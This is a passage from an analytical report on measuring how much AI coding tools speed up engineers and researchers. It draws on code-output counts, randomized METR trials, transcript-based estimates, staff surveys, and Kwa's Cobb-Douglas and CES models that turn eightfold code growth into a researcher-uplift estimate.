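| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
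| Q3 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

Epoch AI summarizes this as a rise from 2% to 8%. The 2% is an unreliable baseline because it represents two days out of 101. The next two quarters have far more data and give about 1%. The figure then rises clearly in 2026, in the same months when Anthropic's line count grew fastest. Epoch AI's intervals for the last quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 are far apart (0.5% to 2.0% against 6.8% to 9.9%). But Epoch AI calculated them as if every day were independent, and the same 41 people supplied all of the days, so the real uncertainty is larger.

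The trend in these estimates is more trustworthy than their level. The three judges agreed closely about which requests were bigger, but on the median request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were half the middle estimates, a "24-hour" day would contain 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could manage without AI. Epoch AI reran 20 requests with more reasoning time and the estimates barely changed, but consistent estimates can still be wrong. METR's comparison with human estimates doesn't show that Epoch AI's estimates are accurate either, because METR's judge was given whole sessions and Epoch AI's judges were given only finished changes.

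Commit dates also introduce error, because someone who works on a change for four days and commits only on the last will appear to have done it all in one day. This could explain some of the long days in spring 2025.

Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved because, without AI, the contributors would have built less or built it differently (task substitution). Verbose code also raises the estimates, since the judges had to estimate the time needed to write the exact code that was merged. They were told that line counts are a weak signal of difficulty, but 550 lines still take longer to write than 300.

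Even at face value, three quarters of the days in spring 2026 came to less than 12 hours. That looks small compared with an eightfold rise in lines of code, but the repository contains only the contributors' public work on one product, and they may have spent much of their time on code that OpenAI keeps private.

### Review as the next bottleneck

If an engineer spent four hours a week in 2024 reading her colleagues' code, and everyone now merges eight times as many lines, reading at the old pace would take her 32 hours a week. That would leave too little time for her own work, so she has to read faster, skip parts, leave more of the checking to AI, or let the review queue grow.

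Once Claude's code is as good as people's, Anthropic expects its staff to stop writing code and only review it. Many of them, though not all, think Claude's code is already roughly that good. Human review is already a bottleneck there. The company ran its automated reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a substantial gain, because all of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, but the other two thirds would still have reached users.

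Data from other companies do not yet show a growing review queue. Arcolano found that the time from first commit to merge was 24% shorter at full AI adoption. But that interval includes both writing and waiting time, so a large drop in writing time could hide slower review. His data also end in late 2025, when fully autonomous agents accounted for less than 0.2% of merged pull requests.

Such agents shift even more of the human effort to review. In April 2026 Honeycomb introduced one that writes a change after an engineer assigns it a task, with no further human involvement until review. By June it accounted for 8.4% of merges, but all its work since April had added only about 5,500 lines, or 0.3% of the codebase. Counting merges therefore makes its contribution look much larger than counting lines does.

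While people have to approve every change, the number of merged pull requests can grow only as fast as people can review them, even if agents produce far more code. If the company then lets AI approve routine changes, a backlog of finished work can merge within weeks, and the count would jump even though the agents had not improved. Someone who sees only the merge count would think AI's abilities improved later than they did, and probably more suddenly. Records of when each pull request opened and merged would help distinguish faster review from better agents.

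### Reverts, rework and defects

A faulty change can add more to the count of merged pull requests than a sound one, because the original, the revert and the corrected version each count once. If a team reverts and resubmits five of every 100 changes, it will record 110 merges. A constant revert rate inflates the total but not its percentage growth, so reverts make a team appear to speed up only if that rate rises.

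Arcolano found no statistically significant link between AI adoption and either the share of pull requests that teams reverted or the number of bug reports they opened. He considers the finding provisional. Teams did resolve more bugs, apparently because they used AI to work through old reports.

Reverts are fairly easy to find because they usually identify the change they undo, but ordinary rework is harder to spot. If an agent merges a careless function on Monday and another agent repairs it on Thursday, the records show two changes that both look useful. Epoch AI removed six pull requests from its data because they re-applied reverted code or imported code written elsewhere. But its judges saw one pull request at a time, so they could not recognize when one repaired a mistake made in an earlier one.

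Counting only the lines that survive deals with part of this problem, since it excludes code that is soon deleted or rewritten. Honeycomb, which does this, saw its codebase double in sixteen and a half months, to more than 1.94 million lines in May 2026. The previous doubling took nearly three years. Much of the added code was therefore still in place in May 2026. But surviving code can still be wordy, and useless code may survive because nobody bothers to remove it.

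Defects can also cause incidents, in which something breaks for users. Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024, 32 in the first quarter of 2026 and 53 in the second. By then, its engineers had 2.9 times as many incidents to deal with as in 2024, and roughly 2.5 times as many merges. This is consistent with each change being about as risky as before, but some of the additional merges will be repairs.

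### Which count to distrust most

Commit counts are the easiest to inflate. A lab could multiply them by telling its agents to save more often, and no reviewer would object. Line counts are harder to inflate by accident on that scale, but verbosity and low-value code probably account for a good part of Anthropic's eightfold rise in lines. Merged pull request counts inflate least, as long as people review the requests properly and their size stays steady. They are also the most likely to lag behind the work done, because changes wait for review and a request three times as long still counts as one.

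Within a single lab, it is therefore useful to compare how fast these counts grow. If lines rise much faster than merges, pull requests are getting longer, and reading a sample can show whether they also do more. If the number of open pull requests rises much faster than merges, agents are submitting work faster than people are checking it.

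## How much faster do people work with AI when it is measured directly?

Counts of merged code don't show how long the work took, or how long it would have taken without AI. To measure that difference more directly, researchers have timed people working with and without AI, used agents' logs to estimate how long finished work would have taken by hand, and asked people how much AI helps them. The results range from a slowdown to a thirteenfold time saving. Models improved a lot between the earliest and latest studies, but even the results from early 2026 differ widely, partly because "how much faster" can mean several things.

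### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Once AI makes some tasks quicker, people change what they work on. METR therefore distinguishes between old tasks, which a person did on a typical day before AI was available, and new tasks, which the same person does on a typical day now. Some of the new tasks may not involve AI at all. This gives three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time that the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
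- Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the new tasks.
- Uplift in value is the value of a day's work with AI, divided by the value of a day's work before AI.

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends half of an eight-hour day on documents and half on pull requests. AI doubles her speed on pull requests but doesn't help with documents, and she still spends half her day on each.

| | Before AI | With AI |
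|---|---|---|
| Time for one document | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Time for one pull request | 1 hour | Half an hour |
| A day's work | 4 documents, 4 pull requests | 4 documents, 8 pull requests |

The work she used to do in an eight-hour day would now take six hours, so the uplift on old tasks is 33%. The work she now does in eight hours would have taken twelve without AI, so the uplift on new tasks is 50%. The uplift in value is between the two, depending on how well extra pull requests can substitute for extra documents. For illustration, METR sets value equal to the square root of the product of documents and pull requests. The value of her day then rises from 4 to about 5.7, or by 41%.

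Value falls between the other two because she chooses her own tasks. With AI, she could have kept her old mix and done a third more of everything. She preferred the new mix, so it must be worth at least a third more than her old day's work. Without AI, she could have done two thirds of her present day's work in eight hours. She preferred the old mix, so two thirds of her present output is worth at most as much as her old output, and all of it is worth at most 1.5 times as much. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) proves the general result, which economists already knew from studying how shoppers respond to changing prices.

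The proof assumes that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much, and that people choose the most valuable mix of tasks they can. The second assumption is doubtful, because people divide their time according to how much they think AI helps, and may also use AI to learn how it works. METR warns that such complications could even reverse the order of the measures.

The measures differ more when AI speeds up a task by a larger factor. Suppose a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, while a document still takes one hour. With the same formula for value, the engineer again spends half her day on each.

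| Measure | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request) | 8 hours ÷ 4.8 hours | 67% |
| Value | 4 ÷ 1.79 | 124% |
| New tasks (4 documents and 4 pull requests) | 24 hours ÷ 8 hours | 200% |

She could truthfully say that AI lets her do her present work three times as fast, though her output is only about 2.2 times as valuable. Greenblatt calls the threefold speedup current work acceleration. The 2.2 figure is close to researcher uplift, because Cunningham and Whitfill also define uplift in value as the extra time someone would need without AI to produce equally valuable work.

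### Cadillac tasks

Uplift on new tasks exceeds uplift in value the most when people do things only because AI has made them easy. METR's researchers call these "Cadillac tasks". Cunningham and Whitfill report that one of them began using Claude Code to build apps for himself when Claude Opus 4.5 became able to produce a working app in one attempt. An app that would have taken him months now takes minutes, so his uplift on new tasks is very large.

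But he had built almost no apps before, which shows that they weren't worth months of effort to him. Earlier AI tools had already reduced the effort, and he still built almost none, so the apps weren't worth even that smaller effort. His gain in value was therefore modest. The uplift on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by any factor, because a task can be worth very little and still take a very long time by hand.

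Cadillac tasks can be worth doing. Building an app in ten minutes is sensible if it saves an hour, but crediting AI with saving the months the app would have taken without it overestimates the benefit. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that this overestimate partly explains why workers report feeling two to ten times as productive while economic growth remains modest.

### Timing people at work

In METR's early-2025 trial, developers thought they worked faster with AI, but they worked more slowly. From February to June, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source repositories. They described each task before starting it, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for that task. On average, they misjudged AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points.

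The slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools, as METR (2025) noted, but the misjudgment still matters because surveys depend on people's own estimates. METR knows of no other study that has compared perceived and measured gains for the same people on the same measure.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. It had data from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial, and covered more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. METR (2026) reports these estimates:

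| Group | Change in time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast. Both intervals for late 2025 include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, a problem that a larger sample wouldn't fix.

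Some developers declined to take part. METR thinks the main reason was that they expected more from AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One admitted to avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

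A few missing tasks of that kind can hide most of the benefit. For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours with AI. If nine would also take two hours by hand and the tenth would take twenty, AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20. If the developer withholds the tenth task, the trial detects no saving. METR notes that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but they are probably the ones AI helps most.

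Some developers were less likely to finish the tasks they submitted if they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Developers also struggled to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. For these reasons, METR thinks its estimates of the speed-up are probably a lower bound. From conversations with participants, it concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than in early 2025, but it couldn't determine how much more.

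The trials also don't exactly match any of the three measures of uplift. Developers chose their tasks knowing that they might have to do them by hand, so they probably didn't submit an app that would take months to build that way. They may still have submitted tasks that they wouldn't have considered before AI. METR therefore thinks the mix was probably somewhere between the tasks developers did before AI and those they do with it. Developers also worked on one task at a time, so the trials could miss gains from running several agents at once.

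### Comparing one model with another

METR has since tried a design that avoids asking people to work without AI. In the pilot described in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had the same task of speeding up a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). METR randomly assigned each person to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and allowed eight hours of active human time.

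People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Everyone did the same task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks that suited AI, and Cadillac tasks, which people take on only because they have AI, couldn't inflate the result. No one had to give up AI to take part.

The figure compares two models, though, so it doesn't show how much faster either group was than people without AI. Optimizing a script is also unusually well suited to AI agents, since they can run the script after every change and see at once whether it got faster, while a researcher deciding which experiment matters most gets no such feedback. Because METR counted active human time, the figure may not include hours in which an agent worked alone, which also affect how soon a lab gets a result.

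A US export-control order created an accidental experiment on June 12, 2026, when it made Fable 5 unavailable for roughly two and a half weeks. Most of the developers who relied on that model in Claude Code returned to Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article, describes a paper in which Yining Hua of Harvard found that these developers' merge rates barely changed. Five other model upgrades in 2026 also produced no reliable increase in merged work, whereas adopting a coding agent in the first place made a much larger difference.

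Both findings may be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so the developers had less to lose. Merge rates also depend on review, which a better coding model doesn't necessarily speed up. The shutdown is therefore weak evidence about how long work takes, but it suggests that a large speed-up on a well-defined task can have little effect on how much work a team finishes.

### Estimating savings from agents' logs

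METR's transcript study used a model to estimate how long seven staff members' Claude Code work would have taken without AI. For sessions from January 2026, METR found time savings factors of about 1.5 to 13, much larger than the figures from its trials.

To calculate the time spent with AI, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted once even if the person was using several sessions. This rule can undercount the time, because twenty minutes of reading an agent's code without typing wouldn't count, which would make the saving look larger. It can also overcount, because a single short message counts as ten minutes of work.

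The estimate of time without AI is less certain. Of the 34 human estimates that METR used to check the model, 26 came from four staff members judging their own sessions. One person made the other eight after seeing only the resulting pull requests and issues. The model's estimates correlated well with the human ones (0.83 on a logarithmic scale), so it was fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones, but it overestimated how long most of them would take.

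At the end of a few working days, METR also asked several of the staff how many times faster Claude Code had made the work they used it for that day. All their answers were below the study's central estimates, and most were below its 90% interval. People in the early-2025 trial overestimated how much AI sped them up. If these staff did too, the study's estimates are even further above the true speedup than their answers suggest.

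METR calls the time savings factor a soft upper bound on how much more productive the staff were, for several reasons:

- Some of the work was worth little. One staff member said that 3.5 of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI. They made up about 47% of the time that the eight would have taken by hand.
- The sessions leave out work that people chose not to give to Claude Code, which is probably the work where it would help least.
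- People specialize. A staff member who knows a tool well would have needed less time than the generic experienced engineer whom the model had to imagine.
- The model judged each session alone. If someone undid a change the next day, or started again in a new session after a failure, it could credit the same work twice.

Excluding the 47% of work that people wouldn't have done by hand reduces a fourfold saving to about twofold (2.1). This understates the saving because such work can still be useful, but counting it in full overstates it.

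Time spent away from the agent reduces the overall gain further. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes for four hours at four times her old speed and then spends four hours in meetings. Her day's work would have taken 20 hours without AI, so her overall uplift on new tasks is 2.5. If she also split her days evenly between coding and meetings before AI, her uplift on old tasks is 1.6, because eight hours of her old work would now take five.

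The bound is soft because other AI tools may help people too, not just Claude Code. If the researcher had saved even more time by using a chatbot for other work, her total gain could exceed the factor for coding. METR thinks that was unlikely for these seven people.

The person with the highest factor ran at least 2.3 main agents at once on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Running agents in parallel may be a large source of savings that METR's trials missed. It may also lead people to find extra work for idle agents, and the study could not measure how valuable that work was.

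The selection of tasks also affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%, based on people regularly using it for 11% of work, weighted by wages, and cutting the time for that work by 80%. METR objects that the 80% comes from the requests that people choose to bring to Claude. A translator who gives Claude the easy paragraphs saves 80% of the time on those paragraphs, but not on all the work that the economists' database lists under translation.

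### Asking people about speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. It asked separately about the speed and value of their work, defining value as what they, their team or their leadership would find valuable.

METR asked respondents how many months they would have needed without AI "to deliver equally valuable work to that which you delivered last month". The answer estimates one person's uplift in value. METR also asked about value as a fraction, and designed that question so that someone who would have needed two months should answer about one half. Another question had respondents imagine that their team had to replace them with people who had the same skills and knowledge but no AI, and say "how many copies of you would it need to hire". That answer is closer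 to parallel labor acceleration.

The median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times for the value questions, and the median for speed was 3 times. METR had expected the speed figure to be higher because of task substitution. It gives the example of an academic who spends four hours of her week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If she does the other 36 hours of work at her old speed, her week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, an uplift of 3.9 times, even though the website might add almost nothing to her research.

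METR was surprised that the gap between speed and value wasn't larger. People may do fewer Cadillac tasks than METR supposed, or they may have been thinking of speed when they answered the questions about value. The answers weren't precise enough to settle this. Results from the months and fraction questions should have matched but didn't. People also didn't clearly say that they would need more copies than months, even though adding staff helps less than speeding up existing staff.

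Other signs suggest that the answers are too high. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two others made claims that didn't fit what METR knows of agents' abilities. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. It couldn't judge the remaining two.

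METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. They know about the misjudgment in the first trial, which may have made them more realistic or just more reluctant to give a high number. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

Respondents also estimated their gain in value for March 2025, and the median was 1.3 times. That month falls within METR's first trial, in which developers felt about 20% faster while their tasks took 19% longer. The respondents' recollections are therefore much closer to what those developers believed than to what METR measured. The developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. If respondents overestimated their 2026 gain in value by the same factor, a median of 2 would correspond to a real gain of about 1.4. But that factor may have changed since the trial, and it comes from different people estimating speed rather than value.

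The sample may be biased as well. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those who did may have unusual views on AI. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month, which at least suggests that people find them useful. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

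### Anthropic's staff polls

Anthropic has published its staff's estimates of their uplift from AI alongside several models. For Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, heavy users reported a median uplift of 2 times and a mean above 3, according to Hjalmar Wijk in a thread that wunan quoted on the forum LessWrong. Fewer than 20 people answered, so one or two very high answers could account for much of the gap between the median and the mean.

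Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. In an external review, METR (2026) concluded that the survey provided little evidence about that risk. It criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but based on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

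For Mythos Preview, Anthropic polled 130 people on Slack and reported a fourfold productivity uplift. The larger sample reduces the influence of a few unusual respondents, but it doesn't correct for people interpreting the question differently. When Greenblatt criticized the poll, Anthropic had not published the wording of the question or how long people spent on it. METR guesses that staff in Anthropic's surveys may be thinking of the tasks they now do and how long those would take without AI. If so, the fourfold figure is an estimate of uplift on new tasks, and Cadillac tasks inflate it.

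Another statement by Anthropic suggests that the figure doesn't measure researcher uplift. The company estimated that for AI's help to staff to double its overall progress, the uplift would have to be roughly ten times what it observed, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt replied, in a piece published by Redwood Research, that a true researcher uplift of about fivefold would probably be enough. Either Anthropic's view of how staff productivity affects progress is very different from Greenblatt's, or the poll measured something looser than researcher uplift.

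### Two lower estimates

Greenblatt's best guess was that researcher uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, or about 1.75 for research engineering alone. He described both figures as low-confidence and imprecise. He also thought that Anthropic employees who had considered the question in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. He defined exactly what he was estimating, but his estimates are judgments rather than measurements.

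In February 2026 Amodei put the total speed-up from AI at 15% to 20%. His staff's answers were much higher, but they described a different quantity.

| Estimate | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial, late 2025 | 1.04 to 1.22 | Measured speed on tasks that developers were willing to risk doing by hand |
| METR's transcript study, January 2026 | 1.5 to 13 | Estimated time savings on tasks done with Claude Code |
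| Amodei, February 2026 | 1.15 to 1.2 | Total speed-up, including work that AI barely helps |
| METR's survey, early 2026, value | 1.4 to 2 | Perceived uplift in value |
| METR's survey, early 2026, speed | 3 | Perceived speed, probably on new tasks |
| Anthropic's poll on Mythos Preview | 4 | Perceived productivity, probably on new tasks |
| Greenblatt, after that poll | 1.55 | Researcher uplift at Anthropic |

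Greenblatt's and Amodei's estimates are surprisingly consistent. Greenblatt's method converts a researcher uplift of 1.55 into an overall progress speedup of about 1.18, which is in the middle of Amodei's range. This isn't strong confirmation, since the conversion is uncertain and Amodei spoke before Mythos Preview came out. But it shows that a company's staff could be 1.5 times as productive while its models improved less than 20% faster.

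Both estimates now look low for late 2026. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, whereas METR's November assessment found Anthropic's models improving at about twice their earlier pace. Greenblatt may have underestimated the uplift from the start, or it may have grown since his estimate. METR's pilot makes growth plausible, because the models it compared were only months apart and the newer one nearly halved the human time needed, an 80% gain in speed. If even a quarter of that gain carried over to the rest of researchers' work, an uplift of 1.55 with the older model would become about 1.9 with the newer one.

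## What does eight times as much code imply about researchers' speed?

Developers hold back tasks from trials, and staff misjudge how much AI helps them. In July 2026 Kwa tried to avoid both problems by estimating how much AI speeds up researchers from Anthropic's count of merged code, which showed its staff merging eight times as much as before. He assumed that they divide their time sensibly between coding and other work, and concluded that coding agents alone have probably more than doubled researchers' speed, with 2.5 times as a reasonable central estimate.

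This is Kwa's own view, and others at METR disagree. He notes that Claude checked his mathematics but no other person did.

### Turning code into research

A production function is a formula that gives the amount of output from the amount of each input. A bakery's might give the number of loaves from the hours of labor and oven time. Kwa's gives the value of research from the amount of code and of all other research work, such as thinking, writing and running experiments.

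His simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use widely:

research output = code^β × other work^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Doubling both inputs doubles the output, but doubling only the code raises it by less. If β is a half, twice as much code gives 41% more research.

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, spends *t* of them coding, and has an AI that makes her coding *g* times as fast. Her output is

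(*g* × *t*)^β × (40 − *t*)^(1−β) = *g*^β × *t*^β × (40 − *t*)^(1−β).

Since *g*^β just multiplies everything else, it has no effect on which value of *t* gives the most research. If 20 hours of coding was the best choice before AI, it still is. She therefore does as much other work as before, and all her extra code comes from coding faster. If her code output rises by a factor *M*, then

researcher uplift = *M*^β.

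If *M* is 8 and β is a half, the uplift is √8, or about 2.83. The same formula gives an uplift of about 1.6 for the last quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's code output was 2.5 times its old level, and about 2.4 for the following quarter.

| Share of time spent coding before AI (β) | Uplift implied by eight times as much code |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.68 |
| 33% | 2.00 |
| 50% | 2.83 |
| 60% | 3.48 |
| 70% | 4.29 |

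Kwa used 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. He says he is quite uncertain about it and a more thorough analysis should vary it. If Anthropic's staff spent less than a third of their time coding before AI, the uplift is below two even if the new code is as good as the old.

The formula also assumes that AI gives no help with other work, which is surely too pessimistic. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

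### How easily code replaces other work

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, σ, is 1. If the time needed to produce a given amount of code falls by 1% relative to other work, researchers produce about σ% more code relative to other work. When σ is 1, they keep spending the same hours on each. When σ is above 1, code is a good substitute for other work, so they move hours into coding. When σ is below 1, the two are complements, and researchers move hours out of coding to keep up with the other work that the new code requires.

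Nobody knows σ for AI research, so Kwa repeated the calculation with a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

research output = [β × code^ρ + (1 − β) × other work^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs equal 1 before AI, and the formula approaches Cobb-Douglas as σ approaches 1. If researchers divide their time in the best way both before and after AI, the uplift *U* and the growth in code *M* are

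*U* = [β × *g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

Anthropic has published *M* but not *g*, the speed-up per hour of coding. For each value of σ, Kwa found the *g* that would produce eight times as much code and then calculated the uplift. Here are three of his cases, converted into a 40-hour week:

| | Before AI | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding speed per hour | 1 | 23.3 | 8 | 4.2 |
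| Hours spent coding | 20 | 6.9 | 20 | 37.9 |
| Hours spent on other work | 20 | 33.1 | 20 | 2.1 |
| Code produced | 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Other work produced | 1 | 1.66 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Researcher uplift | 1 | 2.75 | 2.83 | 3.07 |

With σ at 0.5, extra code is of limited use without more planning and analysis, so the researcher cuts her coding to about seven hours. To produce eight times as much code in a third of the time, she must be coding 23 times as fast. Her total output rises only 2.75 times, because her other work has grown by only two thirds and limits the total.

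With σ at 3, the researcher codes for almost the whole week because code can replace nearly anything else she used to do. She spends nearly twice as many hours coding, which explains part of the eightfold rise in code, so her coding speed has risen only 4.2 times. But she loses little by neglecting her other work, and the uplift is 3.07.

As σ rises, the eightfold figure implies a smaller speed-up per hour, but each unit of that speed-up is worth more. METR's interactive chart *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* shows that these two effects almost cancel. The uplift stays within 3% of 2.83 for any σ between 0.5 and 2.

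The cancellation depends on code having grown by roughly this amount. For values of σ near 1, Kwa derives the approximation

change in ln *U* ≈ β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × (σ − 1).

The −ln *M* in the brackets reflects the lower speed per hour, and the squared term reflects its greater worth. They cancel when ln *M* is 2, or *M* is *e*², about 7.4. Anthropic's 8 happens to be close to that. If the true growth in useful code were 4.4 times, the uplift would range from about 1.97 to 2.22 as σ went from 2 to 0.5, which is wider but still fairly narrow.

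Coding speed would be less informative than code output. If Anthropic had instead published an eightfold speed-up per hour, the implied uplift would be 2.2 with σ at 0.5 and 4.5 with σ at 2. Kwa therefore prefers to estimate uplift from code output, because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time. This is an advantage only if they spent their time well.

### Why strict complements don't fit

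In the extreme case where σ is zero, every piece of research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Code output then can't grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − β), however fast coding becomes. This limit is two if β is a half, and it is eight only if coding took seven eighths of researchers' time before AI.

If σ is slightly above zero, eightfold growth in code is possible but requires an extreme speed-up. At a σ of 0.3, staff would have to code about 114 times as fast while spending only 3.5% of their time on it, or less than an hour and a half a week. Kwa finds it reasonable to assume that the speed-up is below 23 times and that coding still takes more than 17% of the week, which implies a σ of at least 0.5.

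Outside evidence suggests a lower number. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing people who adopted AI tools with similar people a year earlier. Autocomplete, which only helps with typing code, raised the number of lines changed by 228%, but commits by 36% and releases of finished software by 10%. They estimated that an elasticity of about 0.25 best reproduces this decline from one stage to the next.

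In Kwa's model, a σ of 0.25 would mean that Anthropic's staff code roughly 270 times as fast and spend about 35 minutes a week on it. The uplift would still be about 2.5, but an estimate that depends on those figures isn't credible. If σ is that low, it is more likely that much of the additional code isn't equivalent to the old code, or that people are writing more of it than is useful.

The two elasticities are different quantities, though. Demirer and colleagues estimated how well code substitutes for the human effort of assembling, reviewing and releasing it, while Kwa's σ also covers reading papers and choosing experiments. Kwa lets researchers move their hours between tasks, whereas Demirer and colleagues held the human effort fixed. They describe their model as highly stylized and the result as suggestive.

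Their results for interactive coding agents such as Claude Code are harder to dismiss. Developers who adopted these agents changed 8.4 times as many lines as before, almost exactly Anthropic's figure. They made 2.1 times as many commits and opened 1.65 times as many pull requests, but published only 1.2 times as many releases. Their uplift would be 2.9 under Kwa's simple formula.

A release can contain more than it used to, so the factor of 1.2 may understate the gain. The developers also worked on public projects, and not all lines changed on GitHub are merged. But the study shows that lines of code can rise eightfold while finished software increases only slightly. In research, the equivalent of a release is a result that changes how a company trains its models.

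### When AI speeds up the unimportant code most

The models so far treat all code alike, but AI probably saves more time on a plotting script than on the code that controls an expensive training run, where a subtle error can waste weeks of computing. Kwa therefore built a version that separates low-stakes from high-stakes code. He assumed that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so if researchers write plotting scripts 27 times as fast, they write training code three times as fast. He also assumed an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between the two kinds of code, which means that more of one can't easily make up for less of the other.

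| Low-stakes share of coding time before AI | Speed-up on low-stakes code | Speed-up on high-stakes code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.4 | 2.1 | 2.33 |
| 70% | 13.8 | 2.4 | 2.39 |
| 50% | 22.6 | 2.8 | 2.49 |
| 30% | 44.9 | 3.6 | 2.66 |

In the 50% row, a researcher who used to spend ten hours a week on each kind of code now spends about five on low-stakes code, producing 11.8 times as much of it, and about fifteen on high-stakes code, producing 4.2 times as much. Her total output is eight times what it was, but its value is only 6.2 times as high because she needs both kinds. The square root of 6.2 is 2.49.

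Kwa rejects shares outside this range. A lower share would require even larger speed-ups on low-stakes code, and a higher share would mean that people at a frontier lab spent over 90% of their coding time on code that hardly mattered. The estimate is also less stable than before, moving by 11% to 17% at the ends of the range as the elasticity between the two kinds of code goes from 0.5 to 2.

Kwa's formulas for this version are slightly inconsistent. He treats the share in the left column as the researchers' best choice before AI, but his formula for the value of code implies a different best choice in every row except the 50% one. The conflict disappears if we measure each kind of code relative to its pre-AI amount and weight it by its pre-AI share of coding time. The uplifts down the table then become 2.76, 2.62, 2.49 and 2.40. They now fall instead of rising, but the range is almost the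 same, so his conclusion still holds.

A more uneven speedup would not support it. Suppose AI sped up only low-stakes coding, which took a quarter of coding time, and people still divide their coding time as they used to. People would have to write low-stakes code 29 times as fast to raise total code output eightfold (0.25 × 29 + 0.75 = 8). But this work took up only an eighth of the working week, so the uplift would be 29^(1/8), or about 1.5.

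Kwa considers this implausible because people now write very little code by hand, so AI must be saving them some time on important code too. He also cites METR's survey, in which people reported roughly twofold gains. Neither point is conclusive. Developers in METR's first trial willingly used AI even though it slowed them down, and the survey answers may be too high for the same reason.

### Wordy code and barely useful code

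Kwa's estimate of the uplift falls below two most easily if the eightfold figure overstates the growth in useful code. Wordier code alone could bring the estimate down to about two. With Kwa's verbosity factor of 1.83, the uplift is 2.09 if all code is alike, or between 1.84 and 2.08 in his version with two kinds of code.

One reader thought that AI probably uses 25% to 66% more lines than people for the same function, and up to twice as many when needless tests and instruction files for agents are included. The reader added that people trim AI's code before it goes into a product but trim much less in research. A reply gave a plausible range of 1.25 to 2.5 times as many lines as people write. If the ratio is 2.5, the uplift would be about 1.8.

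Code can also be concise and correct but of little value, as with many of the Cadillac tasks that Cunningham and Whitfill describe. One of Kwa's examples from METR is someone redoing a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check.

His model already allows for some of this, since each additional line is worth less than the one before, especially when σ is low. He also argues that even barely useful code has some minimum value if people choose sensibly. Suppose a tool would have taken 25 hours to write by hand and now takes one. Anyone who spends that hour on it must think the tool is worth at least an hour of their ordinary coding, so its code is worth at least 1/25, or 4%, of ordinary code that would have taken as long to write. Most people at METR get less than a 25-fold speed-up on such tasks, so the minimum is a little higher.

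With a minimum of 4%, the discount could be very large. The table shows how the estimate changes if half of the merged code is worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, both with and without an adjustment for wordiness.

| Assumption about the new code | Growth in useful code | Uplift with β at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the old code | 8 times | 2.83 |
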